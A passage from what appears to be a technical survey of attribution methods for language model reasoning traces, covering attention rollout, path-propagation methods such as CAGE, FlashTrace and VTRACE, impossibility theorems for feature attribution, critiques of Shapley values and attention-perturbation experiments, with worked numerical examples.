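Pooling rules differ in how much they let noise in the token scores build up over a step. If two steps have no effect on the answer, their token scores are random and average zero, and one step is four times as long as the other, then the absolute sum will be about four times as large for the longer step. The mean absolute score will be about the same for both. Under the square-root rule, the longer step will still be about twice as dark. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ would cancel the growth of a signed sum of noise, because positive and negative terms partly offset each other, but this rule sums absolute values, which can't offset each other.

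The square-root rule reduces the bias toward long steps without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that the segments they classed as important made up about 33% of segments and 45% of tokens. They say important segments are longer on average because unimportant ones tend to repeat earlier text or break off early. The pooling rule could also account for part of the difference.

Averaging creates the opposite bias. Adding ten filler tokens with a score of zero to step A leaves its absolute sum at 1.2, but lowers its mean absolute score from 0.4 to 0.09, just below B's 0.1. Its square-root score also drops below B's, from 0.69 to 0.33, so a wordier phrasing of the same thought has reversed the ranking on both measures. Direction consistency also depends on length. A one-token step always has a consistency of 1, while the scores in a long step of pure noise mostly cancel, which pulls its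 consistency toward 0.

Attention maps are biased toward the beginning of the text because more positions can attend to an early token than to a late one. Suppose each token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, so that the token at position $i$ gave each one a weight of $1/i$. In a text of 4,200 tokens, the first token would receive a total of $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \cdots + \frac1{4200}$, or about 8.9, and a token in the middle would receive about 0.7. The first token would look about 13 times as important as the middle one purely because of its position.

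Rollout makes this worse. If three tokens have even attention, the third token's shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67 after one layer, and 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 after two. After 48 layers, the first token's share is more than 0.9999, because it can attend only to itself and so keeps all the share it receives. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested rollout only on models where tokens can attend in both directions, warned of this bias and advised correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to. The distortion can also favor other positions. When *AtMan* applied rollout to a model that reads images and then writes text, the scores were concentrated on the last two patches of the image.

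Attention is uneven in practice, and a token may receive attention for reasons unrelated to its content. An attention head must distribute all its weight even when no token is relevant. If that weight usually goes to the first token, the sentence containing that token will be dark in every row of the heatmap. Summing the token scores in a sentence keeps the whole distortion, averaging them dilutes it, and pooling only the top five almost certainly retains it.

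One partial remedy is to multiply attention by a score that does depend on the output, as Walker and Ewetz do with integrated gradients. A token that receives attention without affecting the answer then gets a low score. Another remedy is to leave out the cells where attention is likely to be high anyway. Bogdan and colleagues measure how much attention a sentence receives from later ones, but count only pairs at least four sentences apart, so that a sentence does not look important just because its neighbours attend to it.

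## Tracing importance back through intermediate steps

In the baker heatmap, the number of trays scored zero for the answer because it affected the answer indirectly, through S2. Any map that scores only direct links gives most of the score to the steps closest to the answer, which makes the prompt sentences that those steps draw on look unimportant.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the reasoning absorbing the score. In one example from RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, the model had to follow a value through a chain of variable assignments scattered over a long text. With extended reasoning, the share of the answer's score that fell on the reasoning rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the relevant prompt tokens ranked lower. Because this was a single example, the direction of the change is more informative than the exact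 figures.

The same thing happens in models that read images. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Evidence* that 58% of a generated token's direct score went to the 20 tokens before it, including 22% to the token immediately before it. Only 0.7% of the answer's direct score went to the image.

The direct scores are correct, since the digits of the answer do come from S3. But to find out which facts in the prompt led to the answer, we have to follow the links through the intermediate steps.

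### Multiplying scores along each path

Walker and Ewetz use the term "row attribution" for methods that keep only the prompt columns and sum them over the output tokens. Their own method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), also uses the scores on generated text.

CAGE starts from a table $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the score of earlier token $j$ for generated token $i$. Leave-one-out, integrated gradients or attention can all fill this table. (In practice, Walker and Ewetz pool it into sentences first.) CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and divides each row by its total:

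$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

Each row for a generated token now holds shares that sum to one. The rows for prompt tokens are all zeros, because the model didn't generate them.

The weight of a path is the product of the links along it. The matrix $A^2$ contains the total weight of all two-link paths between each pair of items, $A^3$ does the same for three-link paths, and so on. CAGE adds them all up:

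$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series ends by itself, because every link leads to an earlier position and so no path can be longer than the text.

Take two prompt sentences, $p_1$ and $p_2$, one step $g_1$ and an answer $g_2$. The step depends 0.8 on $p_1$ and 0.2 on $p_2$. The answer depends 0.1 on $p_1$, 0.3 on $p_2$ and 0.6 on $g_1$. With the items in the order $p_1, p_2, g_1, g_2$,

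$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.58 & 0.42 & 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$p_2$ has a higher direct score than $p_1$, 0.3 against 0.1. But both also contribute to the answer through the step, which adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the score of $p_1$ and only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to that of $p_2$. The propagated score is therefore higher for $p_1$, at 0.58 against 0.42.

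This can be pictured as a random walk that starts at the answer and jumps to an earlier item, with the shares in the answer's row as the probabilities. The walk keeps jumping in the same way until it lands in the prompt. For each prompt sentence, $Y$ is the probability of landing there, so the prompt scores always sum to one. For a step, $Y$ is the probability of passing through it, so the 0.6 for $g_1$ is not a share of that total.

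(Anyone implementing this should use the matrix formula. Walker and Ewetz also print a formula for a single row, but read literally it includes only paths of one or two links.)

Applied to the baker heatmap, the calculation gives these scores for the answer:

| Paths included | P1 (trays) | P2 (rolls per tray) | P3 (rolls sold) | Still on the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
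| Up to two links | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Up to three links | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| All | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

The importance of the trays rises from 0 to 0.23, mostly through paths of at least three links, such as P1 to S2 to S3 to the answer.

### Scoring a whole span at once

Filling the table token by token is slow, because every generated token needs its own attribution. Pan and colleagues say that integrated gradients can take over ten hours for an output of 5,000 tokens. Their method, FlashTrace, scores a whole span of output in one pass.

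FlashTrace builds on Information Flow Routes (IFR), an earlier method that examines how vectors add up inside the model. In each layer, the vector at a position is a sum of several contributions, including one from each earlier token that the position attends to. If $y$ is the sum and $z$ is one contribution, the score of $z$ is

$$\max(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is the amount by which the sum would shrink without that contribution. For $y = (3, 1)$, a contribution of $(2, 0)$ scores 2. A contribution of $(-1, 0)$ works against the sum and scores 0.

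The saving comes from a simple piece of algebra. In one attention head, source token $j$ contributes $a_{ij} v_j$ to target token $i$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is a vector that doesn't depend on the target. For a whole span $S$,

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}$$

So one can first add up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and then do the slower vector work once per source token instead of once per pair. In a test with a prompt of only 100 tokens and an output of 5,000, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and IFR over 38 minutes, making FlashTrace more than 130 times faster. On questions from MoreHopQA, a benchmark that requires combining several facts, FlashTrace was about 16 times faster than a token-by-token version of the same tracing (0.72 seconds against 11.2).

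To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace works in hops. The first pass explains the answer. The scores that land on reasoning tokens then become weights, and the next pass explains the weighted sum of those tokens' vectors. Let $w^{(k)}$ be the prompt scores from pass $k$ and $\rho_k$ the fraction of that pass's score that fell on the reasoning. The final scores are

$$w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

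In the one-step example, the first pass gives (0.1, 0.3) with $\rho_0 = 0.6$, and the second gives (0.8, 0.2). The total is (0.58, 0.42), the same as CAGE's. With more steps the results differ, because a fixed number of hops cuts off the longer paths. Pan and colleagues use one hop after the first pass in their experiments. This corresponds to the second row of the baker table, where the trays get 0.02 instead of 0.23.

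They argue that most dependencies resolve within that one hop. In their own deletion tests, changing the number of hops made almost no difference, and neither did leaving out recursion. That could mean that one hop is enough, or that the tests don't detect what recursion adds.

Summing vectors before scoring them can also make a source token look irrelevant when it pushes two target tokens in opposite directions, because the two contributions can cancel. Pan and colleagues mention this possibility but say they saw no harm from it. They found that FlashTrace can miss evidence spread thinly over many tokens and sometimes scores formatting tokens too highly. They describe the score as a measure of how much information a token passes on, not as a direct causal effect.

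### Adding up every path, for images as well as text

Cutting paths short causes the largest errors when evidence reaches the answer by many weak routes. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an officer's cap is a crucial clue in a picture. The cap influences the answer through words in the reasoning such as "wearing" and "badge". It ranked 164th of the image's 176 patches by direct score, 51st when only the strongest path was followed, and 2nd when all paths were added up.

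Their method, VTRACE, builds its table from the model's internal vectors. For each pair of tokens, it takes the vector that the earlier token contributes through attention and subtracts the average for tokens of the same kind (image or text). It then measures how far the remainder points in the same direction as the later token's overall update. It keeps only positive values and averages them over the layers. The sum over paths is

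$$R = (I - \gamma \hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

where $\hat{W}$ is the table divided by its largest entry and $\gamma$ controls how much long paths count. With $\gamma = 1$, the default, this is algebraically the same sum as CAGE's, with rows and columns swapped.

The important difference is the scaling. CAGE divides each row by its own total, so the total credit stays the same as it is traced back. VTRACE divides every row by the same number, so the links into a token can sum to more or less than one. If they sum to 2 for every token, the credit doubles with each link back, and if they sum to 0.5, it halves. Yuan and colleagues found that $\gamma = 1$ worked best with their own table and about 0.5 with IFR's, so the weight given to distant evidence depends partly on tuning.

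VTRACE then multiplies each token's credit for the answer by one plus the credit that token receives from earlier tokens. This gives higher scores to tokens that lie on many paths.

VTRACE also puts the scores for image patches and words on a common scale. It measures how far the log probability of the response falls when padding replaces the image, the text or both, and uses these drops to compute a Shapley value for the image and for the text. Suppose the drops are 2 for the image, 5 for the text and 6 for both. The image's Shapley value is (2 + 6 − 5)/2 = 1.5 and the text's is (5 + 6 − 2)/2 = 4.5. VTRACE therefore rescales the image scores to make up a quarter of the total, which leaves the ranking among image patches unchanged.

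As Yuan and colleagues included longer paths, the image's share of the answer's credit (before any rescaling) rose from 0.7% to 1.6% with two links, 6.2% with eight and 8.5% with all of them. This shows that the method undoes the absorption, but not that the new scores are right, because adding positive paths that lead back toward the input tends to raise the input's share whatever the model is doing.

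### Dividing up a measured change

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model twice over the same stored response, once with the real prompt and once with an end-of-sequence token in place of each prompt token under study. It then divides the difference in the response's log probability among the prompt tokens, without multiplying links between steps.

Gradients can't do this exactly, because masking is a large change. DeltaTrace replaces them with secant slopes. A secant slope is the change in an operation's output between the two runs, divided by the change in its input. The earlier function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat has a gradient of zero at an input of 2. Its secant slope between 0 and 2 is 1/2, and multiplying that by the input change of 2 gives the full credit of 1.

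When two inputs to an operation change together, DeltaTrace splits the change in the result between them. Say an attention weight goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies goes from 1 to 3, so the product rises by 1.6. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in the value by the average weight (2 × 0.4 = 0.8) and the change in the weight by the average value (0.4 × 2 = 0.8). Working backward through the model in this way gives each prompt token a score, which is positive if the token supported the response and negative if it opposed it.

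Liang and colleagues prove that the scores sum to the measured difference, but the proof doesn't guarantee each token's share. In the example, using the new weight and the old value instead gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. These also sum to 1.6 but divide the credit differently.

Reasoning tokens score zero here because they are the same in both runs, although their internal vectors can change when the prompt changes. The score of a prompt token depends on which part of the response counts as the output. If only the answer counts, masking the number of trays will hardly change the probability of "18", because "48 − 30 = 18" is still in the text. If the whole response counts, masking the number of trays makes "4 × 12" much less likely, which raises that number's score.

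In most of their tests, Liang and colleagues use the whole response, adding up the links from prompt to step and from prompt to answer. This avoids the assumptions that come with multiplying links, but the scores then explain the trace as a whole, and the answer may be only a few tokens out of thousands. An instruction to reply in French could therefore easily outscore every number in the problem.

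### When the links don't chain

Multiplying links assumes that dependence carries over from one link to the next. Suppose the question had been how many rolls the baker sold, and the model first wrote, "The baker fills 4 trays and sells 30 rolls." This step draws equally on P1 and P3, and the answer, 30, draws only on the step. CAGE gives P1 and P3 scores of 0.5 each, even though changing the number of trays wouldn't change the answer.

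Tracing single tokens helps, because the "30" in the step should lead mostly to P3 and the "4" to P1. It doesn't solve the problem completely, since each token's vector also contains information from other tokens. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that linear flow is a simplification, but defend it on the grounds that rollout, integrated gradients and many other methods make the same one.

Clipping negative scores can hide large effects. If a step's raw scores are +2.0, −1.5 and +0.5 for three prompt sentences, CAGE turns them into 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The second sentence had the second-largest effect but now appears to have had none. Clipping also removes support that passes through two negative links. If a warning in the prompt makes a mistaken step less likely, and that step makes the right answer less likely, then the warning supports the answer. But both links are negative, so the path disappears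 from the map. FlashTrace and VTRACE also drop negative contributions.

Clipping and normalising stop scores from growing and switching sign as they are multiplied along a path. Without them, a score of −3 at each link becomes 9 after two links, −27 after three and 81 after four. Walker and Ewetz show an example in which values like these outweigh the scores of the sentences that mattered. They say that relaxing either constraint consistently makes the results worse, but their comparison on 100 questions is more mixed. Normalising the rows clearly helped when the scores came from removing sentences. It made almost no difference when the scores came from attention multiplied by integrated gradients, and one of the two models did slightly better without it.

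Normalising also discards information about how strong the links are. Raw scores of 0.002 and 0.001 become 0.67 and 0.33, and so do raw scores of 20 and 10. As a result, a step the model would have written regardless of the earlier text passes on as much credit as one that depended entirely on the prompt. Because CAGE's prompt scores always sum to one, the map shows the same total influence from the prompt even when the prompt made no difference to the answer.

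DeltaTrace's total is more informative because it measures how masking the prompt tokens changes the probability of the response. If masking them has no effect, their scores sum to zero, though individual scores could still be large and cancel out. VTRACE measures only the split between image and text, and the scores within each still depend on VTRACE's path weights.

### What the model would have written instead

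All four methods score a text that already exists, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do. But Walker and Ewetz call $Y$ a "total influence matrix", which could easily be confused with the total effect that resampling measures.

In the baker problem, the plan S1 had a direct score of 0 for the answer. Adding up all the paths raises its score to 0.28, compared with 0.50 for the multiplication in S2. Propagation seems to have recovered the plan's influence on the course of the reasoning.

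Consider what the total effect depends on, though. The chance of ending in 18, given the text $s$ up to some point, is

$$P(18 \mid s) = \sum_c P(c \mid s)\, P(18 \mid s, c)$$

where $c$ runs over every continuation the model might write before its answer. To find the total effect of the plan, we need this sum with the plan and without it. The heatmap was built from only one continuation, the one that the model happened to write.

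Suppose two models both wrote the baker's trace, and in each, removing the plan lowers the probability of "4 × 12 = 48" from 90% to 40%. In the other 60% of runs without the plan, the first model writes "12 × 4 = 48" and still gets 18, while the second writes "4 + 12 = 16" and gets the answer wrong. The plan therefore has no total effect on the first model's answer but a very large one on the second's. Leave-one-out measures only the probability of the original words, so the two models can have exactly the same table of scores. Propagation uses only that table, so it would give the plan the same score in both.

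## What mathematical results say about feature scores as evidence

Following scores back through a model's reasoning steps can only work as well as the scores themselves, so it matters how much we can infer from one score. Most mathematical work on this concerns models that take a fixed list of numbers, called features, such as a loan applicant's income and debts. The results limit what anyone can infer from a score, even one calculated without error.

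### Completeness and linearity

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove such a limit for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $X$ is a random reference input. Integrated gradients usually uses only one reference input, so the average is the model's output at that reference input.

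Suppose the model is a sum of one function per feature, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$. A method is linear if it gives feature $j$ the same score as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, though completeness requires some smoothness for integrated gradients.

For sums like this, the two properties determine that each feature $j$ gets the score $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. This score depends on the function's values at $x$ and at the reference inputs, but not on how the function behaves just to either side of $x$.

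The theorem also requires that, for any behaviour near $x$, the set of possible models contains functions that behave that way near $x$ and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition because common types can reproduce any function made of straight pieces. Some reference inputs must also lie outside the neighbourhood of $x$. Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near $x$ and any score, some model has both. They build it by keeping the chosen behaviour near $x$, attaching a straight line outside, and tilting the line until the average over the reference inputs produces the chosen score.

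### Different functions with the same score

With one feature, completeness alone determines the score. If the reference is 0 and the input is 1, the score is $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $3x$ up to ½, then $2 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| $2x$ up to ½, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $1 - x$ up to ½, then $x$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

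The first two functions have the same score at 1, but a small increase in the input raises one output and lowers the other. The third also scores 1, but its output doesn't change. The fourth responds exactly as the first does, even though its score of 0 suggests that the input is irrelevant.

Suppose someone sees only the scores and has to say whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. By the theorem, their chance of being right about the hardest rising model and their chance of being right about the hardest falling one can't add up to more than 1. This holds for any way of interpreting the scores, so taking absolute values or pooling them doesn't help. Guessing without the scores already reaches 1, whether by flipping a coin (½ + ½) or by always answering "rises" (1 + 0).

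This is a worst-case result, and the worst cases might be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well the scores showed whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output is sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and two related methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image result may not transfer to text, because the image features were single pixels, which rarely matter as much as the "12" in the baker problem.

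They also consider an average case, with functions of the form $ax^n - x$, a random $a$ and an input of 1. They conclude that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. Their proof assumes that the reference inputs average zero, but the stated conditions don't include this. With $n = 2$ and every reference at 0.9, the stated conditions hold, but the signs disagree only about 1% of the time, because a reference close to the input makes the score behave much more like a slope.

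### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that a conclusion about small changes needs evidence beyond the scores, but not that any particular heatmap is wrong.

Knowledge about the model can make feature scores informative. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much knowledge is enough. In the paper, an explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could be the model, where complexity is roughly the ability to fit random noise. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. For gradients to be informative, it isn't enough to know that the model is differentiable, but it is enough to know that its slope and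 curvature are also limited. An alternative is to guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. The paper deals with tabular data, and people reading a language model's heatmap aren't given a bound on the model's curvature.

Gradients correctly predict the effect of small enough changes. In the table, the slopes at 1 are +1, −1, 0 and +1, which match the behavior of all four functions near that point. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the function bends, which is why Günther and colleagues need the extra assumptions.

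The other option is to change the input and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random trials will detect a sensitive feature, provided there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, ten features can each move by 5%, and the aim is to detect a change of more than 1% in the output. About 20,000 runs detect it more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this method is impractical for exploring a whole trace, but checking one suspicious step takes far fewer runs.

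Neither leave-one-out nor averaged attention is complete. For example, when an answer needs both of two sentences, their leave-one-out scores add up to 2 rather than 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to either method, but that isn't evidence that they are more reliable.

### Objections to Shapley values

Critics of Shapley values have a more specific complaint about how the method handles absent features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dilemma between two ways of filling in a value for an absent feature.

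The first way is to draw the missing value without regard to the values that remain. Suppose the third column of a dataset is always the product of the first two, so a row might read 2, 3, 6. If the method replaces the 6 with a 10 from another row, it gives the model 2, 3, 10, which can't occur in the data. The score then depends partly on how the model handles impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones, so their scores look fair.

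The second way is to draw a missing value that fits the remaining ones. This avoids impossible inputs, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes an imaginary moving company whose applicants are 50% men who lift well, 40% men who don't and 10% women who don't. One of the paper's models hires every man and ignores lifting. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as originally defined gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting well. All the good lifters in the pool are men, so knowing that someone lifts well reveals that the model will hire them.

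The same dilemma arises with text. If we delete a step, the model reads an incomplete trace. If we replace the step with text that fits the rest of the trace, a step can get credit just because it helps to predict another. In the baker problem, the check "18 + 30 = 48" would help to restore a missing "48 − 30 = 18", so it could score highly even if the model never used the check.

Duplicated text also distorts the scores. Suppose an answer requires facts A and B, which score ½ each. If the text then repeats B, A's score rises to ⅔ and each copy of B gets ⅙. B's total falls from ½ to ⅓, even though the answer still depends on the same two facts. Kumar and colleagues derive this shift for duplicate columns in a dataset, and the same arithmetic applies to a trace that restates part of its prompt.

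*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature can be irrelevant to a prediction and still have a non-zero Shapley value, or be relevant and have a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. Both results apply even when the values are calculated exactly. A feature is relevant in this sense if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction.

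A small case shows how this happens. Let the output be 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and take the pair (1, 0). The first input alone makes the output 1, so changing the second does nothing. But if an absent input is treated as equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley values are ⅜ for the first input and −⅛ for the second. The second score is negative because, when the first input is unknown, a 0 in the second makes an output of 1 less likely. Whether this is an error depends on whether one wanted to know about the pair (1, 0) itself or about a range of alternatives to it.

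Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility* that retraining the same kind of model can reverse the order of importance of two strongly correlated features. They prove that no ranking can simultaneously reflect each model, stay the same across retrained models and rank every pair of features (a property they call completeness, unrelated to the completeness above). In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. This is a reason not to generalise from one model's map to another model, but each map could still be right about its own model.

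### The contrastive reply

Merrick and Taly defend Shapley values by arguing that a score explains why the model gave this output rather than the outputs for the reference inputs. Changing the references changes what is being explained, so the scores should change too. The table shows their scores for the same man under a second hiring model, which hires only men who lift well.

| How the method fills in absent features | Male | Lifts well |
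|---|---|---|
| With values that fit the remaining ones (SHAP as defined) | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| With values from actual applicants (KernelSHAP) | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| With each feature drawn separately (QII) | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| With all values equally likely (IME) | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model treats the two features identically, but their scores are equal only in the last row. In the second row, for example, 90% of applicants are male and only 50% lift well, so lifting well distinguishes this man from the pool more than being male does. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the references deliberately. To explain why a lender's model rejected someone, they compare the applicant with accepted applicants only. Income and the debt-to-income ratio then score 0.02 and 0.03, whereas both scored 0.00 when the applicant was compared with all applicants.

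They also warn against averaging scores over references. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a small average score because its positive and negative scores mostly cancelled. Yet it had the largest absolute score of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with individual references.

With padding as the reference for the baker's prompt, the question is why the model gave 18 rather than whatever it gives with no problem to solve. If the reference is instead a second prompt in which the baker sells 28 rolls, the question is why it gave 18 rather than 20. The two prompts differ only in the number sold, so that number gets all the credit and the number of trays gets none. A map is therefore hard to interpret without a stated reference.

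This reply deals well with the complaint that different references give different scores, but it doesn't answer the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which holds even when everyone agrees on the reference. In the table of four functions, a score of 1 correctly accounts for the difference between inputs 0 and 1 but doesn't show what the function does at 1.1. The reply also doesn't make a score a guide to action. Kumar and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At $x = 1$ the score is +2, which might encourage someone to increase $x$, but the function is at its peak and any change lowers it.

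*Shapley in Context* (2026) argues that Shapley values with a fixed reference are a reliable tool for explaining language models because they satisfy a set of axioms, some of which encode financial intuition. Axioms can rule out ways of dividing credit that seem unfair, but they don't establish that the resulting scores predict what the model will do when the text changes. Merrick and Taly themselves conclude that axioms don't guarantee relevant explanations.

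### From fixed inputs to generated reasoning

Once a trace is finished, each row of its heatmap explains a fixed function that maps the earlier text to the probability of the words in that row. This is true of all three links (prompt to step, step to later step, and step to answer). The results above therefore apply to scores on finished text, with one adjustment.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for continuous inputs, although they say the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few values. The theorem applies to integrated gradients because embeddings are continuous, but it then concerns small changes to an embedding, which usually don't correspond to any word. Readers of a heatmap mostly want to know what happens with or without a step, so each step has only two values, present or absent. If the text had just one step, completeness would make its score equal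 to the effect of removing it.

The problem returns when there are several steps. Suppose steps A and B both state the result, and C confirms the format of the answer. The probability of the answer is 0 without A and B, 0.8 with at least one of them, and 1 if C is present as well. The Shapley values are 0.43 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.13 for C. Deleting only A or only B changes nothing, but deleting only C lowers the probability by 0.2, even though C would be the palest step in a heatmap of these values.

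Conclusions about total effects don't carry over, because the later steps are no longer inputs when total effects are measured. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues analyse the same structure in ordinary data in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). Season affects temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Suppose the model predicts 10 extra rentals per degree above average, and the day is 6 degrees above average, 4 of them due to the season.

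| Type of Shapley value | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal (fills in absent features independently) | 0 | 60 |
| Causal, averaged over both orders | 20 | 40 |
| Causal, with the season always first | 40 | 20 |

Heskes and colleagues show that marginal Shapley values can represent only direct effects, so they give the season no credit. The causal versions let the temperature respond when the season changes. In a trace, the plan corresponds to the season and the calculation to the temperature. A causal score for the plan would require resampling, and someone would still have to choose between the last two rows. The order of a text is known, which favours putting the plan first, but doing so also shifts credit away from the calculation.

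Generation also introduces randomness. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the scores may not add up to the total if a method samples a new response every time it needs the value of a subset. For example, if one calculation uses a value of 0.7 for "A alone" and another uses 0.5, the scores of A and B can miss the total by 0.1. Storing one response per subset and reusing it restores completeness, but another set of stored responses could still produce a different map. Scores based on the probability of text already written don't have this problem.

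### Agreement and validity

All these results leave room for scores that come with a tested claim about specific changes, which is what Madsen and colleagues require in their 2026 definition of faithfulness. They call its two conditions agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of every intervention in a stated family, such as masking any one token, to within a tolerance $\xi$:

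$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the model's raw score for output $y$ before it becomes a probability, $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in that score, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change predicted from the attribution scores without running the model on the altered text. Validity means that training prepared the model for these interventions. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods fail on agreement because people care about larger changes than a gradient measures. They also argue that SHAP and similar methods usually fail on validity.

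Leave-one-out scores are the measured effects of single deletions, so their agreement with those deletions is hardly a prediction. The sum of two steps' scores does predict the effect of deleting both, but that prediction fails when the steps duplicate each other. Shapley values and integrated gradients would agree with deletions if the effects of the steps simply added up. CAGE's scores and raw attention weights are shares, so they predict no particular change in the output until someone calibrates them. The learned attention weights of Cohen-Wang and colleagues and surrogates like ContextCite are better candidates, because they were fitted to predict the effects of removing text.

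Validity is harder to achieve, because an ordinary language model learns from complete text. Madsen and colleagues address this by training their model, Steerling-8B, to restore masked tokens, which gives it a trained way to represent missing information. This supports masking tokens, but it gives less support for masking whole steps. If training masks each token independently with a probability of one half, it will hide all of a given 15-token step in only about one in 33,000 cases, and about half the surrounding text will be missing too. A heatmap of steps would be better supported if training also masked whole sentences.

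Some interventions need no special training because they produce ordinary text. For example, one can change the number of rolls in the prompt, or cut the trace after S1 and let the model continue. A step heatmap could be faithful with respect to these changes, but only if its scores predicted what the model writes next, and a single finished trace doesn't show that.

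## Experiments that change attention weights or internal features

Researchers can test an attention weight by overwriting it in a trained model, running the rest of the calculation and checking whether the output changes. Several groups did this in 2019 and 2020, mostly with small text classifiers, and disagreed about whether the results ruled out attention as an explanation. More recently, researchers have measured the effect of preventing a model from attending to a piece of text, then used those measurements to learn how to combine attention weights to predict that effect.

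### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and computes a vector, called a hidden state, at each word. A single attention layer weights these hidden states, and the classifier sees only their weighted sum. For a yes-or-no question, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

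where $h_t$ is the hidden state at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ holds the output layer's parameters and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the words identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey or baseball, both correlations were around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, attention agreed far better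 with gradients (0.65 on the film reviews), so noise from irrelevant words may affect the rankings but can't fully explain the low correlations.

Next, they changed the attention weights while leaving the hidden states alone. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched, one text at a time, for the weights that differed most from the originals without moving the prediction by more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". They found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

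In some cases, changing the weights did change the prediction, such as when the model inferred from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest this was because a few words in these notes are decisive.

### Removing the largest weights

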